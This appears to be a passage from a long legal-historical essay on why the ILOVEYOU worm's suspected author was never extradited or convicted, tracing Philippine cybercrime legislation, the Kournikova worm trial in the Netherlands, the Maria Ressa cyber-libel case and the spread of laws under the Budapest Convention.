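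The missing offence prevented de Guzman's extradition, and would have done so even if nobody in Manila had ever filed a complaint. His Philippine citizenship did not protect him, because Article 6 of the extradition treaty rules it out as a ground for refusal. The dismissal of August 2000 did not protect him either, because Article 4 bars extradition only after a conviction or acquittal and expressly provides that a decision not to prosecute is no bar. Brenner, by contrast, writes that the Philippines could not extradite de Guzman because it could not prosecute him.

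The place of the crime was a more serious difficulty. In *Philippines, like most other countries, lacks resources to fight cybercrime*, an Associated Press report by Teves (2000), Brenner said that the crime could be either the release of the worm or the damage it did, which was spread around the world. If the offence took place wherever a machine lost files, part of it took place in the United States and the treaty applied in the ordinary way. If it took place at the keyboard in Manila, Article 2(4) applied, and the Philippines had to extradite only if its own law punished similar acts committed abroad, which it did for a short list of crimes such as counterfeiting. Otherwise, the government could still choose to put the case before its courts, so it could have removed this obstacle.

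Finally, the United States would have needed evidence. Separately from dual criminality, Article 7(3) requires enough evidence to establish probable cause under the law of the requested country. The Philippines later failed to meet this requirement when it sought the extradition of Rod Strunk, the husband of the murdered actress Nida Blanca, under the same treaty (Soto, 2025, *How Rod Strunk Beat the Philippine Government*). Murder is a crime in both countries, but an American court refused the request because it found the evidence of a conspiracy inconsistent and conflicting. The evidence against de Guzman was also weak, though it might have met the lower standard of probable cause.

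### Could a later request have succeeded?

The treaty sets no date on which the act must be a crime in both countries. Article 2(1) uses the present tense, "is punishable", and after 14 June 2000 hacking was punishable under Philippine law by more than a year in prison. An American prosecutor could have argued that an extradition request made in September, for example, satisfied the clause. De Guzman would not have been punished retroactively, because he would have stood trial under an American statute that was in force well before he acted.

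Philippine case law gave some support for this. In Wright v. Court of Appeals (1994), which concerned an Australian request, the Supreme Court held that the constitutional ban on ex post facto laws does not prevent an extradition treaty from covering crimes committed before it took effect, because such a treaty is not a criminal law. Article 19 of the American treaty likewise extends it to earlier crimes. But both the ruling and Article 19 concern only whether the treaty must predate the conduct, and leave open whether the conduct must already have been an offence in the requested country.

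The contrary argument is that dual criminality protects people from being handed over for something their own country allowed when they did it. In 1999 the House of Lords, then Britain's highest court, took that view of British extradition law in the case of the former Chilean dictator Augusto Pinochet. It held that the conduct must have been a crime in Britain when it happened, which excluded most of the torture charges against him. A Philippine court would not have had to follow the ruling, but it would probably have found the reasoning attractive, because Philippine judges read criminal statutes strictly. Refusal is still the most likely outcome of a late request.

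Other countries were in no better position to extradite him. The Government of Canada's *Treaty on Extradition Between Canada and the Republic of the Philippines* (1990) also requires that the act be punishable in both states. The Philippine extradition law of 1977 allows extradition only under a treaty, and most of the countries the worm hit had none with the Philippines. A later survey by UNAFEI, a United Nations crime-prevention institute in Tokyo, lists just 13 Philippine treaty partners. Singapore, where de Guzman says he sent the first copy, is not among them, and neither are Belgium or Germany. Britain is on the list but signed its treaty only in 2009, so it had none when Pinsent Masons' *Lack of law for Love Bug case* named it as a possible destination in May 2000.

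### Did any country ask?

There seems to be no public record that any country requested de Guzman's extradition or filed charges on which to base a request. Five days after the outbreak, Teves reported that the United States had not said whether it would seek extradition. Franklin Ebdalin, a senior Philippine official for legal affairs, said that Washington could request a suspect's extradition but not demand it.

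In May 2003 Diaz told The Philippine Star that the FBI was working for extradition and had been "in the process of filing charges" when he last spoke to it. Three years after the worm, the United States had apparently not taken the first step that the treaty requires. Diaz said that the Bureau would gladly help if an American court issued a warrant, as it had with the congressman Mark Jimenez, whom the Philippines had extradited a few months earlier. He also said, "Our law is not retroactive," but stressed that the act was a crime in the United States. He evidently did not think that the lack of a retroactive Philippine law ruled out extradition.

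We can only guess why the Americans held back. They may have accepted the Philippine view of dual criminality or doubted their evidence. Brenner also raises the possibility that when a worm harms many countries at once, each may leave the prosecution to others, assuming that another country suffered more.

The United States would not have needed the treaty if de Guzman had travelled there. Such a trip was conceivable, because Voice of America reported that he had received several job offers, at least one from a company in Silicon Valley. In November 2000 the FBI caught Ivanov and another Russian hacker by inviting them to job interviews in Seattle with a company it had invented. But the Bureau told The Philippine Star that de Guzman had never left the Philippines and had no passport.

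Legal scholars have treated the case mainly as an argument for countries to adopt common laws. Marc Goodman and Brenner used it this way in *The Emerging Consensus on Criminal Conduct in Cyberspace* (2002). The case illustrates a jurisdictional gap well, because many countries had an applicable law but the suspect was in one that did not. It is weaker evidence that extradition law failed, since no court ever had to apply it.

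### The Anna Kournikova worm

Nine months after ILOVEYOU, a similar worm came from the Netherlands, which did have a law against such worms. On 11 February 2001 Jan de Wit, a 20-year-old from Sneek, made an e-mail worm with a ready-made toolkit and posted it to an Internet newsgroup. It posed as a picture of the tennis player Anna Kournikova and mailed itself to everyone in the victim's address book, but it did not damage files. De Wit gave himself up three days later. He said he had wanted to show how naive computer users were (Lambers, 2001, *Prosecution of Author of “Kournikova” Virus*).

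Dutch lawmakers had already considered whether computer data counts as property, the question that troubled the Philippine prosecutors. Koops (2010) explains in *Cybercrime Legislation in the Netherlands* that they decided it did not, since copying takes nothing away from the owner. They therefore reviewed property-based offences, such as theft and damage, and wrote separate provisions for data. The resulting Computer Crime Act took effect in March 1993. Its Article 350a(3) made it a crime to spread "data intended to cause damage by replicating themselves in a computer".

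Koops calls this wording awkward, because only worms do their damage by replicating. Lawyers generally assumed that it covered other malicious programs too, since the legislature had intended this, and a new law dropped the reference to replication in 2006. Until 2009, tricking people into revealing access codes did not count as fraud under Dutch law if the codes were not used. In the Netherlands, de Guzman would have faced a clear charge for the worm and perhaps a disputed one for the passwords.

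At the trial in September 2001, the two sides argued about damage and intent. The Register (2001) reported that de Wit's lawyers asked the court to dismiss the case because the worm had done so little harm, and that de Wit said he had posted it without thinking. The FBI submitted a damage figure of 166,000 dollars from 55 firms, which the court found insufficiently detailed. But the judge did not believe that de Wit had failed to foresee the consequences. De Wit worked in a computer shop and had collected about 7,200 viruses, so he "must have been very aware of the consequences of his acts", as quoted in The Register's *Kournikova virus author loses appeal*.

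The court convicted him and ordered 150 hours of community service; the prosecution had asked for 240. The offence carried up to four years in prison, though the police court that heard the case could impose no more than six months. Lambers says the sentence was mild partly because the damage was limited and it was a first offence. An appeal court upheld the sentence the following year.

Because the Netherlands had a suitable law, prosecutors could charge de Wit with what he had actually done. The law also required a definite mental element, which the judge inferred from what de Wit knew about viruses. De Guzman's "It is possible" might have fared no better in that courtroom. But the Dutch prosecutors also had a confession, so they never had to prove who had been at the keyboard, which was the weakest point of the Manila investigation. A suitable law also doesn't guarantee a severe sentence,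 although ILOVEYOU destroyed files and would presumably have brought a longer one than de Wit's worm, which mostly clogged mail servers.

The Dutch law had been in force for almost eight years when de Wit released his worm, and it did not deter him. Not everyone in Sneek took the offence seriously. Hans Franken, who had chaired the committee that prepared the 1993 Act, told the Dutch senate in 2006 what he recalled of the mayor's reaction. He said the mayor had gone on television, proud that Sneek was now known worldwide, and had offered de Wit a job with the municipality.

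## The Electronic Commerce Act of 2000, its use and its successor

On 10 April 2000, 24 days before ILOVEYOU appeared, the Philippine Senate passed a bill against hacking that expressly covered "computer viruses and the like". The bill became the Electronic Commerce Act, which came too late to apply to Onel de Guzman. The worm probably hurried the bill's last steps, but the senators had already written its provisions on hacking and viruses. Geronimo Sy, a prosecutor who later headed the Department of Justice's cybercrime office, wrote in *A Short History of the Development of Cybercrime Legislation in the Philippines* (Sy, 2015) that the worm "pushed Congress" to pass the Act. Nando Times' *Philippine president signs e-commerce law* (2000) reported that criticism over the worm had spurred President Joseph Estrada to sign it.

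### A bill older than the worm

Four senators filed the bill, S. 1902, on 15 February 2000, according to the Philippine Senate's *Legislative History*. Two committees endorsed it unchanged the next day. The full Senate then spent nearly eight weeks questioning the sponsors and working through amendments. It passed the bill 16 to 0, with one abstention, and the bill went to the House of Representatives on 11 April.

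The bill's sponsors were focused on trade. Their explanatory note, in the Philippine Senate's *Committee Report No. 179* (2000), presents the bill as a way to adopt the United Nations' 1996 Model Law on Electronic Commerce, a template for giving electronic records the same legal force as paper. The note promises more electronic trade and does not mention hackers. The senators seem to have added the hacking offence themselves, since the drafters marked it "NU", apparently for "new", as they did other passages that do not come from the model law.

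Cutler (2000), in *Philippines / Cyber Law*, a Voice of America report, said that a bill had been before Congress for four years, partly because legislators did not understand it. That bill cannot be S. 1902, and the model law itself was less than four years old. There may have been an earlier bill that lapsed, in which case the charge of haste is even weaker.

The Senate's record shows no progress between 11 April and 6 June, when the Senate asked for a conference committee to reconcile its bill with the House's version. The House approved the reconciled text on 7 June, the Senate approved it on 8 June, and Estrada signed it on 14 June. Embarrassment over the worm is a likely reason for this speed, though Congress usually ends its yearly session in June and may have wanted to clear its business. The record has no date for the House's own bill, so it is unclear how far the House had got by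 4 May.

Nando Times reported that the Act took effect on signature, but Section 42 required publication first. The Official Gazette's *Republic Act No. 8792* (2000) notes that two newspapers printed the text on 19 June, 13 days after the conference request. If the House had moved that quickly when it received the Senate's bill in April, the Philippines would have had a law against releasing a worm about ten days before someone in Manila released ILOVEYOU.

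### Which words came first

The Senate's third-reading text is the Philippine Senate's *An Act Providing for an Electronic Commerce Law and for Other Purposes*. The printed copy names as authors the ten senators who joined on 4 April but omits three who joined on 10 April, so its wording was settled before the worm. The House's version is the Philippine House of Representatives' *Electronic Commerce Act of 2000*, or House Bill 9971. The hacking offence changed as follows:

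| Part of the offence | Senate bill as filed, 15 February | Senate text passed 10 April | House Bill 9971, undated | Final Act, signed 14 June |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unauthorized access to a computer system, or interference in it | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Access in order to corrupt, alter, steal or destroy | Yes | No | Yes | Yes |
| Introducing "computer viruses and the like" | No | Yes | No | Yes |
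| Absence of the owner's knowledge and consent | No | Yes | No | Yes |
| Resulting damage to data, or its theft or loss | No | Yes | No | Yes |
| Fine of at least 100,000 pesos and six months to three years in prison | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |

The senators added the virus wording during their debates in March and early April, about a year after Melissa. The House bill does not mention viruses. Either the representatives drafted it before 4 May, or they did so afterwards without thinking much about the worm.

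The conference committee mostly combined the House and Senate texts. It took the virus clause from the Senate and restored the words about access "in order to corrupt, alter, steal, or destroy", which were in the House bill and had been in the Senate's February draft. It widened the hacking clause to cover any "information and communication system" and added "electronic documents" to the data the clause protects. These additions suit a commercial statute and have no particular connection with worms.

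The committee also left out open-ended wording, so the final Act has a closed definition of hacking. Both the February draft and the House bill defined hacking as acts "including, but not limited to" the ones listed, and the House bill also punished "infliction of damages" and "misuses" of electronic documents. An open-ended list of crimes is hard to reconcile with the principle of legality, because nobody can tell beforehand what else it covers.

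If the worm had shaped the Act, one would expect to see it in the penalties, but the penalty for hacking did not change between February and June. Lawmakers had chosen the three-year maximum when they were thinking about trade, and they kept it after the worm disrupted offices around the world. They set the same penalty range for online piracy, in a clause that came from the House. A residual clause allows up to six years for other violations of the Act, so improperly passing on a confidential document could bring twice the longest sentence for hacking.

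### What Section 33(a) requires

Section 33(a) of the final Act makes hacking an offence. It covers unauthorized access to a computer system, interference in one, and access in order to corrupt, alter, steal or destroy. Introducing viruses is an example of these acts, not a separate offence. In each case the offender must have acted without the computer owner's knowledge and consent.

The clause also requires damage, but it is unclear how far this requirement extends. The words "resulting in the corruption, destruction, alteration, theft or loss" of data come directly after the mention of viruses. They may qualify the whole offence, so that a hacker who looks around without harming data commits no crime. Or they may qualify only the virus example, so that intrusion alone is a crime but introducing a virus is one only if it harms data. Philippine judges resolve real doubts in criminal statutes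 in favour of the accused, which supports the first, narrower reading. On either reading, a prosecutor who relies on the virus wording must show that data was damaged, stolen or lost.

Section 33(a) states a mental element only for access "in order to" do harm, which requires that purpose. For offences outside the Penal Code, Philippine courts generally ask only whether the accused acted voluntarily, but they require criminal intent where the act is wrong in itself. Destroying a stranger's files may well be such an act, so it was arguable whether a conviction for it required criminal intent.

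The clause has no mental element, meaning it does not require the offender to know what the program does, so read literally it covers the victims too. A clerk who opened the love letter set off a program that introduced the worm into her colleagues' computers without their consent and destroyed their files. Only the prosecutor's good sense would have protected her from being charged.

Section 33 also does not punish writing a worm, keeping one on a disk, or trying and failing to release one. It has no rule on acts that cross borders, so it is uncertain whether a Filipino who attacked foreign computers from abroad would have committed an offence under Philippine law.

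The penalty is both a fine and prison, because although Section 33 opens by allowing a fine "and/or" imprisonment, the prison term in paragraph (a) is "mandatory". The minimum fine of 100,000 pesos was worth about 2,350 dollars in June 2000. The maximum is "commensurate to the damage incurred". That seems fair when one company is hacked, but it is awkward to apply to a program that spreads without its author's further involvement.

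### ILOVEYOU under the new Act

If Section 33(a) had been in force on 4 May, it would have fitted ILOVEYOU reasonably well. The words "and the like" would have covered worms, which computer scientists distinguish from viruses because a virus attaches itself to another program. A defence lawyer might have argued that the recipients opened the attachment themselves, but they had agreed only to read a letter and did not know that a program would rewrite their files.

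Damage would have been easy to show. The Act defines an electronic data message as information generated, sent, received or stored by electronic means, which certainly includes a photograph on a hard disk. Prosecutors would not have had to establish that data counts as property. They also would not have had to show that de Guzman received any passwords, because the overwritten pictures would have been enough.

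A worm that damaged no files, such as Jan de Wit's Anna Kournikova worm, would have been harder to prosecute under the Act. In Manila, his lawyer could have argued that no data was corrupted or lost, and the prosecution would have had to rely on "interference" and persuade the court that this did not require damage. De Wit's conviction in the Netherlands did not depend on damaged files because the Dutch statute referred to the replication itself.

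The hacking of accounts at Sky Internet would have supported another charge, because whoever placed the password program there had entered the provider's system without permission and altered what it stored. That charge would have avoided any argument about damage abroad.

Under the Electronic Commerce Act, de Guzman would have faced at most three years in prison for a single offence, compared with five in London or New York and six to ten under the Access Devices Act, the credit-card fraud law. The Bureau would therefore have had a reason to keep the charge under that Act even with a hacking law available.

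Setting the fine would have been close to guesswork, because estimates of the worm's damage differed by a factor of a hundred or more. In the Kournikova case, a Dutch court did not accept even the FBI's far smaller estimate of that worm's damage. A judge in Manila would also have had to decide whether losses in other countries counted, which the clause leaves open. A student who had no money for Internet access could never have paid the resulting fine.

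Section 12 of the Act forbids courts to reject a record merely because it is electronic, which would have made the providers' logs easier to use as evidence. The party producing such a record must still prove that it is authentic, and the logs did not show who had been at the keyboard.

### Critics and convictions

Joseph Alehendro, a Philippine lawyer in Hong Kong, told Cutler in August 2000 that the Act was "just a prototype" and had not kept up with technology. He qualified this with "as I understand it" and, in the published remarks, did not name a crime that the Act missed. Still, the gaps in Section 33 support his criticism. The Act did not cover making or keeping malicious programs and gave investigators no power to preserve a provider's records, so it was an incomplete law against computer crime even by the standards of 2000.

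Observers also disagreed about whether the Act would deter anybody. Manuel Roxas, the trade secretary, doubted it on the day of the signing. He told reporters that people who make such programs have a different psychology, and said, "It is a challenge for them." Alex Magno, a political scientist at the University of the Philippines, expected the Act to discourage hackers at least for a while. He worried more about the country's many software specialists, some of whom would not find work immediately and might hack for entertainment.

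The authorities needed time to develop the means to handle cases under the new law. According to Sy, the Department of Justice, the Bureau and the national police set up their first computer forensic laboratories in 2001. The Supreme Court issued rules on electronic evidence that July, but they did not apply to criminal cases until September 2002, more than two years after Congress made hacking a crime.

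The first conviction came in September 2005. An employee of a university in the southern Philippines pleaded guilty to hacking the government's portal, gov.ph, and other official websites. A Manila court sentenced him to one to two years in prison and a fine of 100,000 pesos.

In May 2006 a court in Quezon City convicted a 22-year-old former call-centre agent. He had broken into the system of a credit-card company, a client of his multinational employer, and through it reached a sister firm's database in the United States. He then used various people's cards to buy goods online, working from an internal network address. He too received one to two years and a fine of 100,000 pesos.

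Sy prosecuted both cases and describes them as the two convictions from "several" investigations, a modest result for six years. Neither man had released a worm, so no court had to decide what the law's wording on viruses meant or whether an accident would be a defence. The fines were the statutory minimum, which suggests that the courts made little use of the rule about damage. Because the university employee pleaded guilty, the prosecution did not have to prove who had committed the offence, which had been the problem in the de Guzman investigation.

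The second conviction is odd because Congress had passed the Access Devices Act to punish exactly this conduct, buying goods with other people's card numbers, and to punish it much more severely. Sy mentions only the sentence under the Electronic Commerce Act. At least in this case, the newer and better-fitting law led to the milder punishment.

### Eleven years of drafting

Work on a fuller law began in 2001 in a government committee on information technology. Elfren Meneses (Efren in The Philippine Star), who headed the Bureau's computer crime division, helped start the work. That year he was still waiting for a decision in the de Guzman case. According to Sy, the group knew that the Act of 2000 was too narrow. It held public consultations, and in January 2004 it organized a conference with officials from the American and Canadian justice departments.

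Congress was slower to act, and the several bills that senators filed in 2004 made no significant progress. One, by Sergio Osmeña, borrowed from the American Computer Fraud and Abuse Act and would have punished "unleashing computer viruses". In 2008 Roxas, by then a senator, filed a similar bill against the kind of hacker he had once thought the law might not deter, and another against the abuse of domain names. Other senators proposed separate statutes on phishing and spyware.

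The Department of Justice meanwhile wanted one comprehensive law modelled on the Budapest Convention, the Council of Europe's treaty on computer crime, which the government had asked to join. Sy drafted it for Senator Juan Ponce Enrile, who filed it in April 2009. The bill history kept by PCIJ, a Philippine centre for investigative journalism, shows that the bill nearly passed. The House passed its version in January 2010 by 175 votes to 1. Nine days later, President Gloria Macapagal-Arroyo certified the Senate version for immediate enactment, but the Senate never finished its second reading.

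The next Congress had to begin again. Both chambers passed the reconciled text in early June 2012, and President Benigno Aquino III signed it on 12 September. This was much slower than the four months S. 1902 had needed, and without an emergency nobody seems to have been in much of a hurry. PCIJ notes that neither bill of 2009 covered libel or raised the penalty for ordinary crimes committed by computer. The Act of 2012 did both, and the conference committee added the second provision, which had not been in either chamber's bill.

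### What the Act of 2012 changed

The Cybercrime Prevention Act (text published by WIPO, the United Nations agency for intellectual property) replaces the single hacking offence with a list of offences. Two of them would have mattered most in the ILOVEYOU case in 2000.

The first is data interference under section 4(a)(3), which punishes the "intentional or reckless" alteration, damaging, deletion or deterioration of computer data without right, "including the introduction or transmission of viruses". The added mental element excludes the innocent clerk, who neither meant to destroy files nor knowingly risked doing so. It would also have weakened de Guzman's only public defence, because a person who builds a program that mails itself to strangers, knows what it does and lets it escape by accident may well have been reckless.

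The offence of misuse of devices covers earlier steps. It punishes anyone who, without right, produces, distributes or uses a program "designed or adapted primarily" for committing an offence under the Act, or who possesses one intending to use it that way. A similar rule covers passwords. If this had been the law in 2000, prosecutors would not have needed to prove that de Guzman released the worm. Writing a working version of the password stealer described in his thesis proposal could have been an offence, as could making or keeping the program on "Diskette 17". The threat beside that program to release another would have been good evidence of intent.

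An offence of this kind can unintentionally cover security researchers, who also write and collect hostile programs. The Act protects them through the words "without right" and "primarily". It clearly requires criminal intent for possession, but its punctuation leaves it unclear whether producing or distributing a program also requires intent. A researcher who shares a sample with a colleague therefore cannot be sure that a lack of criminal intent would be enough to avoid liability.

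A separate offence, system interference, covers hindering the operation of a computer or network. This closes the gap for worms like de Wit's, which clog mail servers without damaging files. The Act also punishes attempts.

The penalties rose steeply. Data interference carries *prision mayor* (six years and a day to twelve years in prison), a fine of at least 200,000 pesos, or both. If the target is critical infrastructure, the prison term is twelve years and a day to twenty years. As before, the maximum fine depends on the damage. The new Act also provides that Section 33(a) of the Act of 2000 is "modified accordingly", but does not specify how much of the old clause remains in force.

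Section 21 lets Philippine courts try a Filipino for an offence under the Act wherever he commits it. They can also try a person of any nationality if one element of the offence took place in the Philippines, if the offender used a computer system that was at least partly there, or if the act harmed someone who was there at the time. A state's claim to apply its criminal law to acts abroad is called extraterritorial jurisdiction. If de Guzman had sent the worm from Singapore and flown home, a Manila court could have tried him under this section. The section does not help Philippine police arrest someone who stays abroad.

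The Act also gave investigators better tools. Providers must keep traffic data and subscriber information for at least six months, and police with a warrant can require them to hand over the relevant data within 72 hours. These powers are of little use against an anonymous account. Access Net had sold its prepaid cards without asking for names, so it would have had only a telephone number and some connection times to preserve.

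### The Supreme Court's ruling in Disini

The Act took effect on 3 October 2012, and six days later the Supreme Court suspended all of it. More than a dozen petitions, many from journalists and lawyers, had challenged it as a threat to free speech and privacy. The court decided them together on 18 February 2014 in Disini v. Secretary of Justice.

According to Sy's summary, the court upheld the offences of illegal access and data interference, including the transmission of viruses. It struck down the ban on unsolicited commercial messages, the power to collect traffic data in real time, and the power of the Department of Justice to block material it considered unlawful on first inspection. It also upheld the offence of online libel, but only for the original author of a post. People who receive a post and react to it commit no crime, and the rules on aiding and attempting do not apply to libel.

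The ban on releasing worms was thus among the least problematic parts of the Act, but because Congress had put it in the same statute as provisions on libel and website blocking, the court's order suspended it for sixteen months along with the rest. During that time, prosecutors presumably had to rely on Section 33(a) instead.

In August 2013, while the case was pending, the Department of Justice sent Congress a second version of the law that left out libel, the other content-based offences, and the higher penalties for using a computer. Several senators, including Ferdinand Marcos Jr., who later became president, proposed similar cuts. Congress did not adopt these changes.

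### The case against Maria Ressa

Libel had been a crime in the Philippines long before computers. The Cybercrime Prevention Act of 2012 applied libel law to anything published "through a computer system", and Section 6 raised the penalty by one degree, a step on the Penal Code's scale of prison terms. Most newspapers were online by then, so the heavier penalty covered much of ordinary journalism.

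The best-known defendant is Maria Ressa, who co-founded the news website Rappler and won the Nobel Peace Prize. In May 2012 Rappler published an article by the researcher Reynaldo Santos that cited an intelligence report linking the businessman Wilfredo Keng to serious crimes. The Act took effect only in October. On 19 February 2014, the day after the Disini ruling, Rappler corrected the spelling of "evasion" in the article. Keng filed a complaint in December 2017.

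The Bureau decided not to pursue it, but the Department of Justice did. Their positions had been the reverse in the de Guzman case. The Department argued that correcting the word counted as publishing the article again, this time under the new law. In June 2020 a Manila court convicted Ressa and Santos and sentenced them to between six months and six years in prison. The judge found that they had offered no proof that they had checked the accusations. An appeals court accepted the republication argument and added eight months and 20 days to their maximum sentence, CBS News reported.

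This formally respects the ban on ex post facto laws, because the act on trial was the 2014 republication. But the justification is weak, since correcting a typing error did Keng no new harm, and the law gave an editor little apparent warning that fixing a misspelling could expose her to years in prison. In 2000, the principle of legality protected an obscure student when the same Department refused to stretch a fraud statute to cover a worm that had damaged computers around the world. It gave much less protection to a journalist who had angered the government of President Rodrigo Duterte.

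The Act matters even if the case reflects Duterte's hostility to Rappler more than any fault in the law, because a criminal statute remains available to whoever governs next. His government did have other means. Asia Sentinel's *Philippine Court Erases Final Duterte Bid to Crush Journalist Ressa* counts 23 cases against Ressa and Rappler, including charges over taxes and foreign ownership. But the Act gave the authorities a heavier penalty for libel published online, where any news organization publishes daily. It also let them argue for more time. Ordinary libel must be prosecuted within a year, but the Department claimed twelve years for online libel because the Act set no limit.

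The courts have since narrowed the offence. In April 2026 the Supreme Court confirmed that the time limit for prosecution is one year from discovery and that online libel is simply libel committed with a computer (Tinsay, *SC upholds one-year prescription period for cyber libel*, 2026). Whether this helps Ressa depends on when Keng discovered the article. In November the court acquitted a woman over Facebook posts about a mayor in Quezon province. Newsbytes.PH's *SC clears woman of cyber libel over Facebook posts about Quezon mayor* (2026) explains that when a post concerns an official's conduct, prosecutors must prove actual malice. They must show that the author knew the post was false or recklessly ignored whether it was. Keng held no public office, so that ruling does not directly cover the Rappler article.

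The government no longer defends the conviction. In March 2026 the Solicitor General, who represents the government in the Supreme Court, urged the court to acquit both defendants, according to The Global Filipino Magazine's *Rappler cleared as Supreme Court terminates landmark ownership dispute*. The recommendation does not bind the court, which appears not to have ruled by early December 2026, more than six years after the conviction.

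## How many countries have since made releasing malware a crime

Most countries could now charge the author of a worm like ILOVEYOU with an offence that fits, but in 2000 many countries besides the Philippines lacked one. There seems to be no count of the countries that specifically punish releasing malware (harmful software, including worms). The nearest substitute is a regular overview by the Council of Europe, an organisation of 46 European states separate from the European Union. According to that overview, *The global state of cybercrime legislation 2013* (2026), 134 of the 193 United Nations members had most of a standard set of computer offences in their law by December 2025, up from 70 in January 2013. One of those offences is damaging other people's data, which ILOVEYOU did on a large scale.

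### The survey of December 2000

The collapse of the Philippine case prompted McConnell International, a consulting firm in Washington, to ask the government officials in its network which laws their countries would use against computer crimes. Its report, *Cyber Crime . . . and Punishment?* (2000), covers the 52 countries that replied. Some governments sent statutes or drafts, and others answered that they had no plans.

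The firm then checked whether each country had extended its criminal law to ten types of offence: data interception, data modification, data theft, network interference, network sabotage, unauthorized access, the spreading of viruses, computer forgery, computer fraud, and aiding any of these crimes.

Thirty-three of the 52 countries had not updated their laws for any of the ten types. Nine had covered between one and five types, and ten had covered six or more. Only the Philippines had covered all ten, while Japan and the United States had each covered nine. The survey lists 13 of the 33 countries with no updated law as working on one. Strope (2000) gave the number as 17 in *Most nations behind curve on cybercrime laws*, an Associated Press report from the day the survey was published.

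The column on viruses is the most relevant to the release of a worm. McConnell found such an offence in only eight countries: Canada, China, Estonia, India, Mauritius, the Philippines, Turkey and the United States.

The top score for the Philippines shows a flaw in McConnell's method, which scored statutes only on paper. The Electronic Commerce Act was then six months old and had not led to any convictions. In the survey's text, McConnell made a weaker claim than in its table, saying that the Philippines had outlawed "most computer crimes". Even that was generous, because the Act did not punish writing malicious programs and its hacking clause did not mention forgery or fraud.

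The method also missed existing laws. McConnell put France and Italy among the 33 countries with no updated law, although France had punished hacking and tampering with data since 1988, and Italy had passed a computer-crime law in 1993 that included an offence of spreading programs meant to damage computers. McConnell did not credit Britain with a virus offence, yet in 1995 an English court had sent Christopher Pile to prison for 18 months under the Computer Misuse Act for spreading viruses. Either these governments sent the wrong documents or the firm read them narrowly. The sample also left out the Netherlands, which had one of the clearest laws anywhere against self-replicating data.

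So 33 is too high and eight is too low, though it is hard to tell by how much. McConnell sold advice on such matters to governments and companies, so it had some interest in finding a problem. But it published its results country by country and put the statutes on its website, so anyone could check the results.

The survey is more useful for showing how much existing laws differed. In some countries, unauthorized access was a crime only if the intruder meant harm. In others, stealing data was a crime only if the data concerned a person's religion or health, or if the thief intended fraud. Many laws protected government computers but not private ones. Two countries could therefore both outlaw hacking and still not meet the dual criminality requirement, because a particular act broke only one country's law. McConnell concluded that most countries wanted a model to follow, and pointed to a treaty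 the Council of Europe was then drafting.

### How the Budapest Convention closes a gap

The Council of Europe's *Convention on Cybercrime*, usually called the Budapest Convention, opened for signature in Budapest on 23 November 2001. It does not itself make anything a crime. Each country that joins must write the listed offences into its own criminal law, and Articles 2 to 6 contain the ones that protect computers and data:

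| Article | What each party must punish | What it would have covered in the ILOVEYOU case |
|---|---|---|
| 2, illegal access | Entering a computer system without right | Logging in to the four hacked accounts at Sky Internet |
| 3, illegal interception | Tapping private transmissions of data by technical means | Probably nothing, since the password program collected passwords stored on the machine |
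| 4, data interference | Damaging, deleting, altering or suppressing data | Overwriting pictures and scripts, and hiding music files |
| 5, system interference | Seriously hindering a computer system by entering, sending or changing data | Clogging mail servers |
| 6, misuse of devices | Making, distributing or possessing a program designed mainly for the offences above, or a password, so that somebody can commit one | Writing the password stealer and passing it on |

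None of these articles mentions worms or viruses. The drafters defined the offences by what happens to a computer and its data, whatever technique is used. A Council of Europe guidance note on botnets (networks of hijacked computers) explains that this neutral wording is meant to keep new forms of malware within the treaty. The note records the common understanding of the member countries. The Dutch took the opposite approach in 1993 with an offence based on replication, and had to rewrite it in 2006.

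All five offences in the treaty require intent, and the act must also be "without right", which excludes people who have permission. The treaty therefore doesn't oblige countries to punish the accidental release of a worm. If the Philippines had copied the treaty word for word, de Guzman's suggestion that he might have released ILOVEYOU by mistake would still have been a defence. In 2012 the Philippine Congress went further and made reckless damage to data a crime too.

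Article 6 also requires the intent that somebody will use the program to commit one of the other offences. This protects people who write or keep hostile software to test a system. While the treaty was a draft, McConnell reported that the computer industry feared a ban on the tools it used for security testing. The final text expressly excludes authorized testing.

The treaty lets countries narrow some of the offences. A country may limit data interference to cases of serious harm. It may also opt out of most of Article 6, as long as it still punishes people who sell or distribute passwords. Two members can therefore have different laws on writing a worm, though both should make it a crime to intentionally release one that does serious damage.

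Shared offences solve the problem of dual criminality, but a country also needs the power to try the suspect. Article 22 requires each party to cover offences committed on its territory. According to the drafters' explanatory report, this includes an attack on a computer in the country even when the attacker is elsewhere. Parties should also cover acts by their citizens abroad if the act is a crime where it happens or happens outside every state's territory. They may opt out of this last rule.

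Article 24 makes the offences extraditable if both countries punish them with a maximum sentence of at least a year in prison. The offences also count as part of any extradition treaty the two countries already have, and countries without such a treaty may use the Convention itself as the legal basis. Some countries, such as France and Brazil, do not normally extradite their own citizens. A party that refuses a request only for that reason, or because it claims the case for its own courts, must hand the case to its prosecutors if the requesting country asks, and must report the outcome. Lawyers call this the duty to extradite or prosecute.

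If the Philippines and the United States had both been parties to the treaty in May 2000 and had passed the laws it requires, nobody would have needed to argue about whether an Internet password is an access device. Overwriting the files would have been a crime in both countries, which would have satisfied dual criminality. Belgium and Germany, which had no extradition treaty with the Philippines, might have been able to request extradition under this one. But the evidence would have been no stronger, and the duty to prosecute requires a country to consider a case seriously but does not guarantee a trial.

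The Philippines joined the Budapest Convention on Cybercrime in March 2018, and the treaty took effect there that July, 18 years after the worm. The country had already had a law modelled on the treaty for more than five years, so it mainly gained cooperation with other members.

By 30 June 2026 the treaty had 82 parties, and another 15 countries had signed it or been invited to join, according to the Council of Europe's *Cybercrime@CoE Update* (2026). China, India and Russia are in neither group. Russia has objected for years to Article 32, which lets police in one member country obtain data stored in another without asking that country's government, if someone entitled to disclose the data consents. Because Russia has not joined, the treaty does not oblige it to extradite or prosecute a hacker in Moscow, although Russian law does punish malware.

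By the end of 2025, 17 of the 33 countries that McConnell marked as having no updated law were parties to the treaty, counting Serbia and Montenegro in place of Yugoslavia. Several of the others, including Egypt and Ethiopia, have passed their own cybercrime laws.

### From 70 states to 134

The Council of Europe's cybercrime office in Bucharest helps governments draft such laws. Since 2018 it has regularly updated a review of the world's cybercrime laws that an earlier Council project prepared in January 2013. It describes a state's offences as "largely in place" when domestic law has specific provisions that correspond to most of the treaty's criminal articles, whether or not the state has joined. A separate column counts the states whose investigators have the matching powers:

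| Date | States with offences largely in place | States with investigative powers largely in place |
|---|---|---|
| January 2013 | 70 | 50 |
| January 2018 | 93 | 74 |
| February 2020 | 106 | 82 |
| January 2022 | 128 | 93 |
| January 2023 | 130 | 96 |
| December 2023 | 131 | 99 |
| December 2025 | 134 | 104 |

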